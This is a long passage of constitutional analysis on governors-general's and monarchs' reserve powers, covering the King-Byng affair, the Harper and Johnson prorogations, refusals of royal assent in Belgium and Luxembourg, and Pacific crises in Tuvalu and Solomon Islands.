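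Byng refused because he thought Meighen should have a chance to govern first. King resigned on 28 June, and Meighen took office the next day.

Meighen then faced a legal problem. At that time, a member of parliament who accepted a paid post as a minister had to give up the seat and win it back at a by-election. Meighen lost his own seat this way and could not spare any more votes, so he appointed his other ministers on an acting basis, without ministerial salaries. The Liberals argued that these men either held office properly, and had therefore lost their seats, or had no right to run their departments. Early on 2 July the House supported the Liberals by 96 votes to 95. One of the 96 had promised not to vote, to balance the absence of another member.

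King resigned after Byng refused his request for an election. Four days later, Meighen made the same request and Byng granted it. King won the election in September, with 116 Liberal seats to the Conservatives' 91, and returned as prime minister.

### Was Byng right?

Eugene Forsey, whose work Charteris later recommended to Kerr, published the fullest defence of Byng in 1943, in *The Royal Power of Dissolution of Parliament in the British Commonwealth*. He argued that Byng was right to refuse King an election because Canadians had voted only eight months earlier, the leader of the largest party had not yet had a turn in office and, above all, King was trying to escape a vote of censure. Forsey compared this to letting a defendant dismiss the jury mid-trial. If prime ministers could always get an election on request, he argued, the House could never hold a government to account, and a prime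 minister who disliked one result could keep asking for another election.

King replied that no British monarch had refused a prime minister an election in about a century, and that a governor-general should treat Canada's prime minister the same way. The British government still chose the governor-general in 1926, so King's supporters saw the refusal as colonial interference. The constitutional scholar Arthur Berriedale Keith also sided with King. Critics added that Byng had been inconsistent because he granted Meighen the election he had denied King.

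Forsey has the stronger argument about the refusal itself. King could have stayed in office, faced the vote and asked again afterwards. His complaint about colonial interference was a good reason to change how Canada chose its governors-general, but it would have applied to any use of the power, however justified. Byng's position was weaker on the evidence that Meighen could govern. Meighen seems to have had only informal assurances from some Progressives, and a party that holds the balance of power can change its mind within a week. Byng was entitled to refuse if Meighen could govern, but he should have asked for a firmer promise of support first.

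The charge of inconsistency also has some force. By 2 July an election was unavoidable, because Meighen had lost in the House and King wanted an election. Byng could decide only who would be prime minister during the campaign. He had refused King on the ground that Meighen could govern, and Meighen's defeat had just shown that he could not. It would have been fairer to offer the office back to King and then grant him the election he had first requested. Forsey could answer that King had given up his claim by resigning in the middle of a censure debate, which is reasonable but would not have persuaded many Liberals.

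No Canadian governor-general has refused a prime minister an election since.

### Harper's prorogation in 2008

Stephen Harper's Conservatives won 143 of the 308 seats in Canada's House of Commons in October 2008, short of a majority. On 27 November the government announced plans to end a public subsidy that the other parties depended on, and offered little to counter the financial crisis. In response, the opposition parties agreed to replace the government.

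On 1 December the Liberals, with 77 seats, and the New Democrats, with 37, signed a coalition agreement. The Bloc Québécois, which favours independence for Quebec, had 49 seats and promised to support the coalition on confidence votes for 18 months. Together the three parties had 163 seats, a majority. They planned to defeat Harper on 8 December.

On 4 December Harper asked the governor-general, Michaëlle Jean, to prorogue parliament. She agreed after they had met for more than two hours, and parliament closed until 26 January, with a budget due on 27 January. She gave no public reasons at the time. In 2010 she said she had taken so long partly to show people that the decision deserved thought. According to Peter Russell, a political scientist she consulted, she agreed on the understanding that parliament would return soon and that Harper would then present a budget.

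The coalition did not last until the budget. Many Canadians outside Quebec disliked its dependence on the Bloc, and within a week the Liberals had replaced their leader, Stéphane Dion, with Michael Ignatieff, who was much less keen on the coalition. Harper's budget included heavy spending to support the economy. Ignatieff's Liberals voted for it in return for regular progress reports, and Harper stayed in office.

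### Why prorogation is a different question

A governor-general who refuses an election has to know who could take over, because the prime minister will probably leave office. If she refuses a prorogation, parliament meets as planned. Had Jean refused, the House could have voted on 8 December, and she would not have had to predict the result. Harper would probably have lost and asked for an election. Jean would then have had to apply the Lascelles Principles, but with a recorded vote against Harper and a rival majority that had just acted together.

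This makes refusing a prorogation look like a smaller step than refusing an election, at least when a confidence vote is days away. Harper's request also undermined the reason Twomey gives for following a prime minister's advice, because Harper was asking Jean to suspend the chamber he answered to before it could vote.

Two good arguments support Jean's decision. First, a prorogation only delays the vote, so its harm depends on how long it lasts. Jean granted 53 days, including Christmas, with a confidence vote on the budget soon afterwards. Second, refusing could have had larger consequences than letting the House vote, because Harper might have resigned immediately, as King did, and Jean would have had to appoint Dion before any vote.

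The coalition's collapse, which people often cite as proof that Jean was right, is some evidence for that view, because a coalition that breaks up in two months might not have governed for 18. But parties in office have more reason to stay together than parties waiting for it, since they would lose ministries and influence if they fell out. The delay removed much of what might have held the coalition together, and it gave Harper time to write a budget that the Liberals could accept. Harper's defenders can call this a good result, since the House got a government it would support. The delay also showed later prime ministers that a threatened government may survive by suspending parliament for a few weeks.

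Peter Hogg, who advised Jean, thought she could lawfully have refused Harper's request because he faced imminent defeat. Her decision to grant it was defensible because she limited the delay. It would have been much harder to defend if Harper had asked for six months, or if she had not known when the House would next vote on his government.

### British Columbia in 2017

British Columbia's lieutenant-governor, who represents the monarch in the Canadian province, faced a clearer choice in 2017. The May election gave Christy Clark's governing Liberals 43 of the 87 seats, the New Democrats 41 and the Greens 3. The Greens then agreed in writing to support a New Democrat government on confidence and supply.

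Clark stayed in office until the legislature met, as she was entitled to do. On 29 June it voted by 44 to 42 that it had no confidence in her government. That evening she asked the lieutenant-governor, Judith Guichon, for another election. Clark argued that the new legislature could not work because a New Democrat government would have to supply the Speaker from its own side, leaving each side with 43 votes and the Speaker to break ties.

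Guichon refused and asked the New Democrat leader, John Horgan, to form a government. Horgan governed with Green support for more than three years, then won a majority in an early election in 2020. The problem over the Speaker disappeared when a Liberal member took the post.

Guichon knew that Clark had lost a confidence vote in the legislature, and she had a signed and published agreement naming the replacement. Byng had neither a confidence vote nor an agreement to rely on when he refused King. Guichon still had to judge whether a one-seat majority could last for a reasonable period, and she could easily have been wrong.

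### When a court does the checking

In late August 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson advised Queen Elizabeth II to prorogue, or suspend, the British Parliament for about five weeks, from the second week of September to 14 October. Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October, and many members of Parliament wanted to use that time to influence how it left. The queen followed the advice, and the prorogation was challenged in court.

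The British Supreme Court ruled 11–0 on 24 September that the prorogation was unlawful. The government had argued that the matter was not justiciable, meaning that a court could not decide it. The judges replied that courts can decide the limits of a legal power. They held that a prorogation exceeds those limits if, without reasonable justification, it prevents Parliament from doing its constitutional work, such as making laws and holding ministers to account. Preparing for a new session normally takes a few days, and the government had given the court no good reason for needing five weeks.

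The judges treated the prorogation as though it had never happened, and the House of Commons met the next day. They did not decide whether Johnson's motive was improper, and they expressed no view on whether the queen could have refused. They ruled on the lawfulness of his advice, so they did not have to find that she had acted wrongly.

A Canadian court applied similar reasoning in 2025 and reached the opposite result. On 6 January Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his Liberal Party had chosen a new leader, and that the governor-general, Mary Simon, had agreed to prorogue parliament until 24 March. The opposition parties had said they would bring his government down. A dispute over documents had blocked most parliamentary business for months, and Trudeau argued that parliament needed a fresh start.

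Two citizens, David MacKinnon and Aris Lavranos, challenged the prorogation in the Federal Court. Chief Justice Paul Crampton dismissed their case on 6 March. He agreed that a court could decide whether a prime minister had exceeded the legal limits of the power, but held that they had not shown that Trudeau had done so. Mark Carney became prime minister on 14 March and obtained an election nine days later, so the House had no chance to vote on Trudeau's government or Carney's before the campaign.

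Trudeau's prorogation was to last 11 weeks, more than twice as long as Johnson's, so length alone does not explain why the courts ruled differently. Trudeau gave reasons that the court could accept as relevant, even though one of them was plainly convenient for his party. The British judges also expected the government to justify the prorogation and found that it had not, while Crampton expected the applicants to prove a breach. Which side bears the burden may decide many cases, since a prime minister can nearly always offer some reason for a new session.

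Courts have clear advantages over a governor-general in these disputes because judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and do not depend on the prime minister for their jobs. But courts are slower. The British ruling came two weeks after Parliament had closed, which was fast for a court, and the Canadian one two months after. A court also cannot easily judge whether a government still has the House's confidence, which was the political question Jean faced in 2008. A governor-general can ask for a shorter suspension or an earlier vote before signing anything.

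### New Zealand in 2026

New Zealand's election of 7 November 2026 may yet lead to a request for a second election. The final count gave Prime Minister Christopher Luxon's National Party and its partners, ACT and New Zealand First, 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour and its allies won 58, and Opportunity, a centrist party new to parliament, won the other seven. According to Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election Leaves Centrist Newcomer As The Decider* (2026), Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, accepted that he could not form a government even with Opportunity.

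Luxon needed a deal with Opportunity, whose leader, Qiulae Wong, wanted stronger climate policy and an end to bottom trawling. His existing partners opposed both. *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (Neville, 2026) reported that by 4 December the parties' negotiators were meeting daily, except that Opportunity and New Zealand First were avoiding each other. No law sets a deadline for forming a government.

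National had also asked for recounts in two seats that Labour had won by 81 and 173 votes. Xinhua's *New Zealand's National seeks recounts in 2 key election seats* (2026) reported that the coalition would regain its majority if both seats changed hands, though other reports said one would be enough. National did not expect the recounts to change the outcome.

Dame Cindy Kiro, the Governor-General of New Zealand, had explained earlier in the year how she would handle such a result. She would look for "quantity and clarity", meaning enough votes in the House and unambiguous public statements about who supports whom and on what terms. The largest party has no prior right to govern. An earlier speech by the Governor-General, *Electoral Commission National Training for Returning Officers*, states that a government needs a majority of the members who vote, which may be fewer than half of those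 elected. Opportunity could therefore let Luxon govern by abstaining, without supporting him.

| Opportunity's seven members | For the government | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Support it | 72 | 58 |
| Abstain | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose it | 65 | 65 |

A motion fails in New Zealand's House on a tied vote. With Opportunity opposed, a no-confidence motion would fail, but so would the government's supply bill. Luxon could then stay in office for a while without being able to fund the state.

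If Luxon gave up on the talks and asked for an election straight away, he would be asking as a caretaker, the head of an outgoing government that handles routine business until a new one takes office. The Cabinet Manual, published by the prime minister's department (DPMC), expects a caretaker to consult other parties before advising an early election. Kiro went further and said he should seek majority support for it. The three coalition parties have 65 votes, one short of a majority, so he would need Opportunity or one of the opposition parties to support an election too.

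Kiro would probably tell him to let the House vote first. Parliament had to meet by 14 January under the original timetable, and the recounts push that date back. The caretaker government would write a speech for her to read, and members could then test whether anybody had a majority. A member could also move to adjourn the House while talks continued, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026).

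Farrar (2026), in *How could there be a second election?*, thinks Opportunity would abstain if the talks failed. Luxon would then win a confidence vote by 65 to 58, and Farrar thinks the governor-general could refuse him an election because his government had survived. He is right that the House should vote before the governor-general decides. But winning that vote would strengthen Luxon's right to an election. Under the Cabinet Manual, a governor-general acts on a prime minister's advice to call an early election if the government appears to have the House's confidence.

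The Lascelles Principles lead to much the same result. The new parliament might well be viable, and a second election would be expensive. The Week's *New Zealand's deadlocked election* cites estimates of up to NZ$180 million and about 14 weeks of preparation. But to refuse, Kiro would also need another possible prime minister. Labour's bloc and Opportunity together have only 65 votes, so a rival would need to win over one of Luxon's partners. For example, New Zealand First's 12 seats would take Labour's bloc to 70. Without such a public agreement, a refusal would leave Kiro with a prime minister who did not want to continue and nobody to replace him.

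Kiro could still reasonably ask Luxon to try governing first, since voters had only just chosen this parliament. Luxon could get round that by declaring an ordinary bill a matter of confidence, a method Farrar describes. If Opportunity could not accept the bill, the party would have to let it pass or help defeat the government. Farrar's latest example of a New Zealand government doing this is from 1929. If Luxon lost such a vote and no rival could form a government, Kiro would have no good ground for refusing an election.

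## May a monarch refuse to sign a law on grounds of conscience?

In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a bill that partly legalised abortion. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced that he would not approve a bill legalising euthanasia. Both were Catholics who objected on moral grounds. Neither could look for another prime minister, as Lord Byng had in 1926, because they objected to parliament's decision and no alternative government was available to reverse it. Both bills became law anyway. Belgium's ministers took over the king's powers for two days and signed in his place, while Luxembourg permanently removed the monarch's power to approve laws.

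### Baudouin's letter

The Belgian Senate passed the abortion bill on 6 November 1989, and the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, passed it on 29 March 1990. Baudouin wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, the next day. *L'article 93 de la Constitution belge et l'impossibilité de régner du Roi* (Behrendt and Vrancken, 2018) reproduces the letter in full. The king feared many people would take the bill as permission to abort during the first twelve weeks. He also objected to a clause that allowed later abortions if the unborn child had a serious and incurable condition, and wondered how disabled people and their families would react to it. Belgium's constitution makes the king a branch of the legislature alongside the two chambers, so he thought signing would make him partly responsible.

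King Baudouin asked whether freedom of conscience applied to everyone except the king. But he also wrote that he could not let his decision block Belgium's democratic institutions, and he invited the government and parliament to find a legal way to proceed without him. Behrendt and Vrancken read this as an implicit admission that he had no veto.

Jean-Luc Dehaene, then a deputy prime minister, recalled in VRT NWS's *Boudewijn, the king who followed his heart* that the refusal "took us all by surprise". According to Prakke's *Swamping the Lords, Packing the Court, Sacking the King* (2006), Martens at first told only his five deputies about it. The king saw each of them separately, and none could change his mind.

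### Two days without a king

On 3 April Martens proposed using Article 82 (now Article 93) of the constitution. Under this article, if the king is unable to reign, ministers must have the inability established and then immediately summon both chambers to appoint a regent. Baudouin agreed the same day. That evening the cabinet declared him unable to reign, and the ministers together signed the bill into law. The justice minister, Melchior Wathelet, signed it twice, once as a member of the collective head of state and once as keeper of the seals.

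The ministers could not give the king his powers back, because a 1945 law reserved that decision for the two chambers sitting together. On 4 April Martens told Baudouin that the law was signed, and Baudouin replied that the reason for his inability to reign no longer existed. The chambers restored his powers on 5 April. Behrendt and Vrancken count 254 votes in favour, none against and 94 abstentions.

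The procedure Baudouin agreed to had kept his father, Leopold III, out of power for ten years. Ministers had declared Leopold unable to reign in 1940, when he was a German prisoner, and parliament passed the 1945 law to stop him from resuming his powers after the war without its consent. He got that consent only in July 1950. His return set off strikes in which three protesters died, and he soon gave way to his son.

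### Was he unable to reign?

Baudouin was unwilling to sign rather than unable in the ordinary sense. He was free and in good health, and he could sign every other document that ministers sent him. The framers of the 1831 constitution seem to have been thinking of Britain's George III, whose mental illness led to a regency in 1811. Lawyers later extended the article to a king in enemy hands. In both cases the king cannot do any of his work. Martens had to read the article much more broadly, so that a king who found it impossible to sign one bill counted as unable to reign at all.

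The best argument for the king is that the article does not define inability and leaves ministers to establish it. Behrendt and Vrancken conclude that a ministerial order is enough to do so, even against the king's will, because ministers answer to parliament for the decision. In this case, both chambers met afterwards and accepted what the ministers had done.

But the sequence of events shows how artificial the inability was. Prakke points out that the ministers thought appointing a regent would take too long, so they used the powers that another article gives them when a king dies. A king too ill to reign could not have approved the plan in advance, or reported his own recovery as soon as the law was signed. The declaration was a legal fiction, though it was probably valid in form because the ministers had the authority to make it.

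The fiction brought the law into force within a week of the final vote without the king's signature, and neither the king nor the government had to resign. It also avoided recognising a royal veto. Every Belgian law still had the approval of a head of state, a role the ministers filled for this law.

It also set a potentially dangerous precedent. Prakke thinks few people would deny a monarch the right to refuse a signature if a government set out to dismantle democracy. But such a government could declare the monarch unable to reign and sign the law itself. This would break the spirit of the article, as Martens arguably did.

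Martens promised a "structural solution" to prevent a repeat, but none followed. Behrendt and Vrancken think a repeat is unlikely because Belgians now accept that the king's signature certifies only that parliament followed the proper procedure.

### Luxembourg removes the power

Luxembourg's parliament had passed the euthanasia bill by 30 votes to 26, according to BioEdge, but still had to complete its work on it when Grand Duke Henri's objection became public in early December 2008. Prime Minister Jean-Claude Juncker said he understood the Grand Duke's problem of conscience, but that "if the parliament votes in a law, it must be brought into force".

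Article 34 of the constitution then required the Grand Duke to "sanction and promulgate" laws and to announce his decision within three months of the vote. The Conseil d'Etat, which reviews Luxembourg's bills, distinguished the two acts in its *Projet de révision de l'article 34 de la Constitution* (2008). Sanction was the monarch's consent as part of the legislature, and a bill lapsed if he did not give it in time. Promulgation is an executive act that certifies that a law exists and orders officials to carry it out. The Grand Duke did both with a single signature.

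Juncker proposed to abolish the Grand Duke's sanction of laws but keep promulgation. Parliament's vote would then be enough to make a law, and the Grand Duke would have a duty to promulgate it. The Conseil d'Etat agreed that this suited a parliamentary democracy. It also accepted that the amendment gave the Grand Duke no right to check whether parliament had passed a law correctly.

The first vote came on 11 December, eight days after Juncker sent the text to the Conseil d'Etat. JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch's legislative role* (2008) gives the result as 56 to 0, with one abstention. Parliament has 60 members, so most of the 26 who had opposed the euthanasia bill must have voted for the amendment. They evidently thought the Grand Duke should not be able to overturn the euthanasia vote, even though they had lost it.

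Opponents of the amendment abolishing Henri's power to sanction laws needed 25,000 signatures to force a referendum and collected 796. On 12 March 2009 all 52 deputies present approved the amendment at second reading. Henri then sanctioned it, using that power for the last time. The euthanasia law applied from 1 April.

The Conseil d'Etat disliked the haste and would have preferred a thorough revision. It counted at least ten constitutional amendments since parliament had made the procedure easier in 2003. A thorough revision would have been too slow for the euthanasia bill. A deputy proposed a full revision in April 2009, but the new constitution came into force only on 1 July 2023 (Wiss, 2023, *In Luxembourg, modernized constitution comes into force*). Its Article 49 keeps the 2009 rule that the Grand Duke promulgates laws within three months of parliament's vote (Luxembourg Ministry of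 Foreign Affairs, 2025).

### Which solution was better?

Belgium's solution protected the monarch's conscience better than Luxembourg's. Baudouin never signed the abortion law, whereas Henri had to approve an amendment designed to let the euthanasia law through and then promulgate the law. If signing a law makes a person share responsibility for it, changing the legal meaning of Henri's signature did little to relieve him of that responsibility.

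Luxembourg also depended on Henri's cooperation more than the lopsided votes suggest. The old Article 34 still applied to the amendment, so he could in principle have refused to approve the amendment too. Parliament would then have been in a far worse crisis, with no lawful way to remove his veto without his consent.

Luxembourg's solution is better for the future, however, because no later Grand Duke can make a law lapse by disagreeing with it, and ministers do not have to pretend that a healthy monarch is unable to reign. It was also easier to adopt, because Luxembourg's parliament could amend the constitution with two votes a few months apart, whereas Belgium has to hold an election first. Once Baudouin was back on the throne, few Belgian politicians had a reason to begin that process.

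The amendment does not remove the problem entirely, because the Grand Duke must still promulgate a law before it takes effect. If he thought even this was wrong, he could refuse, though he would be breaching a duty. A rule like Sweden's avoids the problem by leaving the king out of the process altogether.

### The person and the office

The usual legal answer to Baudouin is that his conscience was not involved, because ministers are responsible for what the king signs and his signature does not mean that he agrees with it. Prakke observes that a signature could hardly mean agreement, since the same king signs for successive governments that undo each other's work.

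Prakke finds this answer too exclusively legal, and he is right. A law could not take effect without the king's signature, so he could reasonably feel some responsibility for the result. Queen Juliana of the Netherlands told her prime minister, Willem Drees, that he might bear the political responsibility, but she bore a moral one for whatever she signed. Monarchs also have a better excuse than most officials who object to part of their job, because they did not choose the role. They can abdicate, but that is a drastic step to avoid signing one law.

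*The Record*, an Australian Catholic newspaper, went further in defending Henri. Its article *Duke pays price of opposing euthanasia* calls a monarch "a man whose conscience is a public good". This is a risky argument for a monarch to rely on. If people value the royal signature as a moral judgement, signing or refusing a law shows whether he approves of it, and he would be taking part in politics every time parliament passed a bill.

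Prakke notes that in August 1990 Baudouin signed, in the usual way, a law setting up a committee to evaluate the abortion law. Because he had already refused to sign one law on principle, people could reasonably ask what his other signatures meant, a question that doesn't arise for a king who signs every law.

Baudouin's comparison with other citizens is also limited, because a king who withholds the only valid signature stops the law for everyone. A doctor who declines to perform an abortion can usually leave the patient free to see another doctor. Freedom of conscience is a good reason for excusing the king from signing, but not for letting him decide what the law should be.

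Baudouin accepted this limit, which is why Belgium could accommodate him. But Prakke questions what the king achieved for unborn children by helping someone else sign a bill he thought too wrong to sign himself. Prakke suggests the gain was publicity, since the refusal made news around the world and Baudouin had asked Martens to give his letter to parliament. This may be too harsh, because the ministers could hardly have suspended a king without explaining why, and a person can refuse to take part in something without being able to prevent it. Still, a public refusal by a popular king puts pressure on politicians, whether or not he intends it.

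A simple rule could protect the monarch's conscience without causing a crisis. If the monarch had not signed a bill within, say, 15 days, the Speaker could sign it instead, without a declaration of inability or a public explanation. The monarch could then no longer stop even the extreme law that Prakke has in mind. But Belgium's king has already lost most of that power, since ministers can suspend him, and a court that can strike down laws would be a better safeguard against such laws.

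### Refusing on ministers' advice

Baudouin and Henri personally objected to bills. The monarch's conscience is irrelevant in the situation Barber describes, where ministers advise a veto of a bill that parliament passed against the ministers' wishes.

The question became urgent in 2019, when Australia's parliament passed the Medevac Bill, which made it easier to bring sick asylum seekers from offshore detention to Australia for treatment, and the British Parliament passed two bills to delay Brexit. *The Reserve Powers in Times of Political Crisis* (Twomey, 2020) examines whether ministers could have had these bills vetoed. All three received assent. Twomey notes that heads of state may have privately warned governments not to ask them to refuse assent, and that such warnings rarely become public.

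The case for letting ministers advise a monarch to refuse assent starts from the monarch's ordinary duty to follow their advice. A second reason is that the government has to carry out the laws parliament passes, even those it opposes. The second Brexit bill required Boris Johnson to seek a delay he had promised not to seek, while the House of Commons would neither remove him nor give him the election he wanted. Johnson could fairly complain that the House should have found another prime minister if it wanted another policy.

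But he could have resigned, which is a better remedy than a veto. The Canadian cabinet took this view in an 1882 order, which the political scientist James Bowden quotes in *No Discretion*, a post on the blog Parliamentum. Ministers who would not submit a bill for assent "must resign and leave to others the duty of doing so". Bowden adds that the House would have no effective answer to a veto, because bringing down the government would not revive the bill.

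The duty to follow ministers' advice also loses much of its purpose when the elected chamber has just overruled them. Twomey further argues that if assent is part of making law and not an executive act, ministers have no right to advise on it.

Procedural mistakes in passing a bill complicate the question of whether a monarch may refuse to sign it. Critics of the Brexit bills argued that the bills affected the queen's prerogative powers, so before passing them Parliament needed her consent, which ministers would have advised her to withhold. Twomey replies that the Speaker had dealt with this objection and the House knew about it when it voted. She leaves open what should happen if a parliament breaks one of its own rules by accident.

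She also allows for a bill that would do immediate harm because of a drafting mistake. In 1922 a Nova Scotia bill would have changed different road rules on different dates, and drivers could have died in the confusion. Ministers could reasonably advise a governor to hold back such a bill until the legislature had corrected it, because the legislature would presumably want that too.

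## What happens when a prime minister will not face parliament?

A prime minister who expects to lose a confidence vote can try to avoid it by keeping parliament from meeting. In most countries with a governor-general, the governor-general summons parliament on the prime minister's advice. Constitutions usually limit the gap between sessions, often to a year, but that still allows a government that has lost its majority to keep governing for months without facing a vote.

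A prime minister who refuses to recall parliament puts a governor-general in a harder position than Michaëlle Jean's in 2008. Harper needed Jean's signature to close parliament, so she could have stopped him by not signing. If parliament is already in recess, the prime minister needs no signature to keep it closed. He can give no advice to recall it, and a governor-general who wants a vote then has to act without advice. Governors-general usually wait for advice because the prime minister answers to parliament, but a prime minister who keeps parliament closed is not answering to it.

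Tuvalu, Solomon Islands and Papua New Guinea, three Pacific countries that share the British monarch, have all had this problem or a similar one since 2011. In each, members of parliament elect the prime minister, and party loyalties are so weak that a majority can disappear within days. The governor-general ended the crisis in Tuvalu, and the courts ended it in Solomon Islands. In Papua New Guinea, the highest court ruled for one prime minister, but another kept running the country.

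### Tuvalu's governor-general acts

Willy Telavi became prime minister of Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000 people, in December 2010 with eight of the 15 votes in parliament. His finance minister died two years later, which left the two sides level. Telavi put off the by-election until the High Court ordered him to hold one. The opposition won it on 28 June 2013, which gave them eight members. Telavi refused to recall parliament, arguing that the constitution required it to meet only once a year.

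The governor-general, Sir Iakoba Italeli, summoned parliament himself for 30 July, but the Speaker refused to take a motion of no confidence. One of Telavi's ministers also resigned his seat, and Telavi argued that parliament had to wait for another by-election. Telavi then asked the queen to remove Italeli. On 1 August, before she had acted, Italeli dismissed Telavi and made the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, caretaker prime minister. Parliament voted against Telavi's government the next day and elected Sopoaga prime minister on 4 August.

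In 1975, Kerr had feared that Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him before he could dismiss Whitlam. Telavi asked her to remove Italeli, but Italeli easily acted first because he could dismiss Telavi in a day, and the Palace took longer than that to consider a removal.

Italeli's decision is also much easier to defend than Kerr's. He first gave Telavi the chance to face parliament, and dismissed him only after Telavi's side had blocked the vote there too. The majority was easy to count in a chamber of 15. Italeli still took a risk, because the eight members who had promised to vote against the government had not yet done so, and the dismissal would have looked like a blunder if one of them had changed their mind. He limited the possible damage by letting the members choose a prime minister within days. Australia's House of Representatives voted to bring Whitlam back after Kerr dismissed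 him.

### May a governor-general call parliament alone?

Solomon Islands had been arguing about this power since 1994. That year's prime minister, Francis Billy Hilly, had won office by 24 votes to 23 but had since fallen to at most 19 supporters. He admitted to the governor-general, Moses Pitakaka, that he had lost his majority and was deliberately delaying parliament. His government had also borrowed more than parliament had authorised. Pitakaka dismissed him and ordered parliament to meet. The Court of Appeal upheld the order to meet, reasoning that a prime minister who admits he has lost his majority but stays in office cannot insist that the governor-general act only on his advice.

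Pitakaka tried the same thing in 1998 with a much weaker case. Six members had reportedly deserted Bart Ulufa'alu's government, but he did not accept that he had lost his majority, and parliament was due to meet on 12 October anyway. On 1 September Pitakaka summoned it for 8 September, solely to debate a motion of no confidence. Ulufa'alu sued. The High Court of Solomon Islands (1998) upheld the summons, ruling that a governor-general may act alone when the normal machinery has become "unworkable or impracticable". It also read the 1994 rulings to mean that only a vote of no confidence allows a governor-general to remove a prime minister, so Italeli's solution would not have been open to Pitakaka.

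Parliament met on 18 September and defeated the motion. The government still pursued its appeal, and in *Prime Minister v Governor General* (1999) the Court of Appeal of Solomon Islands overturned the High Court's ruling and rejected its own reasoning from 1994. Sir Anthony Mason, one of the two judges Kerr had consulted in 1975, wrote the judgment.

Mason relied mainly on two sections of the constitution. Under section 72, the governor-general appoints the time at which each session of parliament begins. Under section 31, he must follow the cabinet's advice unless the constitution requires him to use "his own deliberate judgment" or to act on someone else's advice. Mason listed ten functions that the constitution leaves to the governor-general's own judgment, such as appointing a tribunal to consider the removal of a judge, but calling parliament is not one of them. The constitution's drafters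 had just seen the controversy over Whitlam's dismissal, and they spelled out the governor-general's powers in detail. Mason thought they were unlikely to have left such an important power unwritten.

Mason also gave a practical reason, which was that a governor-general who calls parliament to test a majority must first guess that the prime minister has lost it. He thought a governor-general "ill-equipped" to make that guess where alliances shift so fast. The 1998 vote had just proved Pitakaka's guess wrong.

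Mason's reading of the text is hard to fault, but his practical reason is weaker. Pitakaka's mistake did little harm, because the prime minister he doubted won the vote and stayed in office. Wrongly dismissing a prime minister changes the government, whereas summoning parliament leaves the choice to its members. Mason also expected parliament to meet soon enough without the governor-general's help, since governments need it to approve their spending and no more than 12 months may pass between sessions. Both points are true, but they offer little reassurance when a majority wants to vote now. Still, Mason wrote that it would be unwise to rule out a future crisis that could justify reading the power into the constitution.

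### Fifty-three days in Solomon Islands

On 15 March 2026 ministers began resigning from the government of Solomon Islands' prime minister, Jeremiah Manele. Nineteen of his members changed sides, giving a new opposition coalition 28 of the 50 seats. The coalition petitioned the governor-general, Sir David Tiva Kapu, to summon parliament. According to the Solomon Star, a Honiara newspaper, Kapu replied on 18 March that the Court of Appeal's earlier interpretation left him no power to do so. Manele said he would call parliament "as and when it is appropriate". According to Asia Pacific Report's *Prime Minister Manele holds firm as opposition claims majority in Solomon Islands* (2026), he dismissed the claim that he had lost his majority as "political and not constitutional".

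Manele had good reason to delay, because he needed to win back only three of the 28. The Lowy Institute's *Solomon Islands on the edge, again* (2026) explains that he had survived two earlier challenges by winning over members at the last moment, partly with ministerial posts. He also controlled the funds that members hand out in their constituencies.

The coalition went to the High Court in late March. According to the Solomon Star's *Democracy delayed*, the claimants included the opposition leader, Matthew Wale, and Manasseh Maelanga, who led the independent members. Another opposition member, Peter Kenilorea, told PINA that governors-general had called parliament in similar crises in 1994, 1998 and 2007 (*Solomon Islands MP Kenilorea challenges Governor General defends court move*, 2026). The 1998 summons was a poor precedent because the Court of Appeal had found it unlawful.

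Chief Justice Sir Albert Palmer gave judgment on 14 April. Mason had asked what the governor-general was allowed to do. Palmer first held that the prime minister has a constitutional duty to bring a validly lodged motion of no confidence before parliament at the earliest opportunity once the seven days' notice has run out. Eremae's *Resign Or Face Parliament* quotes Palmer as saying that Manele had two options, to resign or face parliament. Palmer gave Manele three days to act and added that if he did not, the governor-general could summon parliament as a last resort.

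That last point was hard to reconcile with the 1999 judgment, which came from a higher court. The government appealed on 15 April. The same day, the coalition asked Kapu to announce a sitting for 17 April, when the three days would end. Kapu now said he had the power to summon parliament if the prime minister did not, but would not use it during the appeal. Staunton, a journalist at RNZ Pacific, quotes Kapu's promise to act "at the appropriate date and time", which was much the same as Manele's promise.

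The coalition could fairly complain that Kapu, who had earlier lacked the power, now had it and did not use it. But his caution was reasonable, because Manele's three days had not run out and Kapu would have been relying on the most doubtful part of a judgment under appeal. Kapu could still have named a date on which he would act if the courts had not settled the matter by then, which would have left Manele with less to gain from waiting.

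By 17 April the Court of Appeal had suspended Palmer's order. PINA's *Solomon Islands Court of Appeal stalls move to oust PM Manele* (2026) quotes the judges' concern that there might be "irreversible constitutional consequences" before they could decide the appeal. They were right that a fallen government would have been hard to restore. But the suspension also favoured Manele, because every extra week gave him another chance to recover his majority, and a coalition that broke up during the delay would also be hard to restore.

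The judges ruled quickly, finding against the government on 1 May. According to *Court Showdown Ends In Defeat For AG, Parliament To Be Convened* (Eremae, 2026), they held that failing to convene parliament is inconsistent with the constitution once a valid motion is waiting and its notice period has expired. They set aside the parts of Palmer's ruling that compelled the governor-general to act outside section 31 and told the Speaker how to order parliament's business, because the court had no power to do either. They ordered Manele to take "all lawful steps" by noon on 5 May so that parliament would sit by 7 May.

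Manele complied, and on 7 May he lost the vote by 26 to 22, with two members absent. The constitution requires an absolute majority to remove a prime minister, which in a house of 50 seems to mean 26, so the opposition had no votes to spare. It had claimed 28 members in March. There is no evidence that the delay caused the drop, but one more opposition absence would probably have saved Manele. The crisis had lasted 53 days, as long as Harper's prorogation of 2008. The Canadian coalition broke up in that time, and the Solomon Islands coalition barely held together. Parliament elected Wale prime minister on 15 May.

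### Did the judges invent a duty?

Gagahe reports in *Manele questions court ruling* that Manele, in his last speech as prime minister, called the ruling "judicial overreach of the highest order". Manele argued that if the drafters had wanted to require a prime minister to call parliament whenever a motion was ready, they would have said so. Mason had used almost the same argument against the governor-general in 1999. It seems inconsistent to refuse to imply a power for the governor-general because the constitution is so detailed, but imply a duty for the prime minister.

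Of the two implications, the prime minister's duty to advise a sitting is the more modest, because the governor-general still acts on the prime minister's advice. A governor-general who calls parliament against advice contradicts section 31, which requires him to follow it. The duty also gives effect to section 34, under which parliament can remove a prime minister by a vote of no confidence. That section would mean little if the prime minister could decide whether the vote took place.

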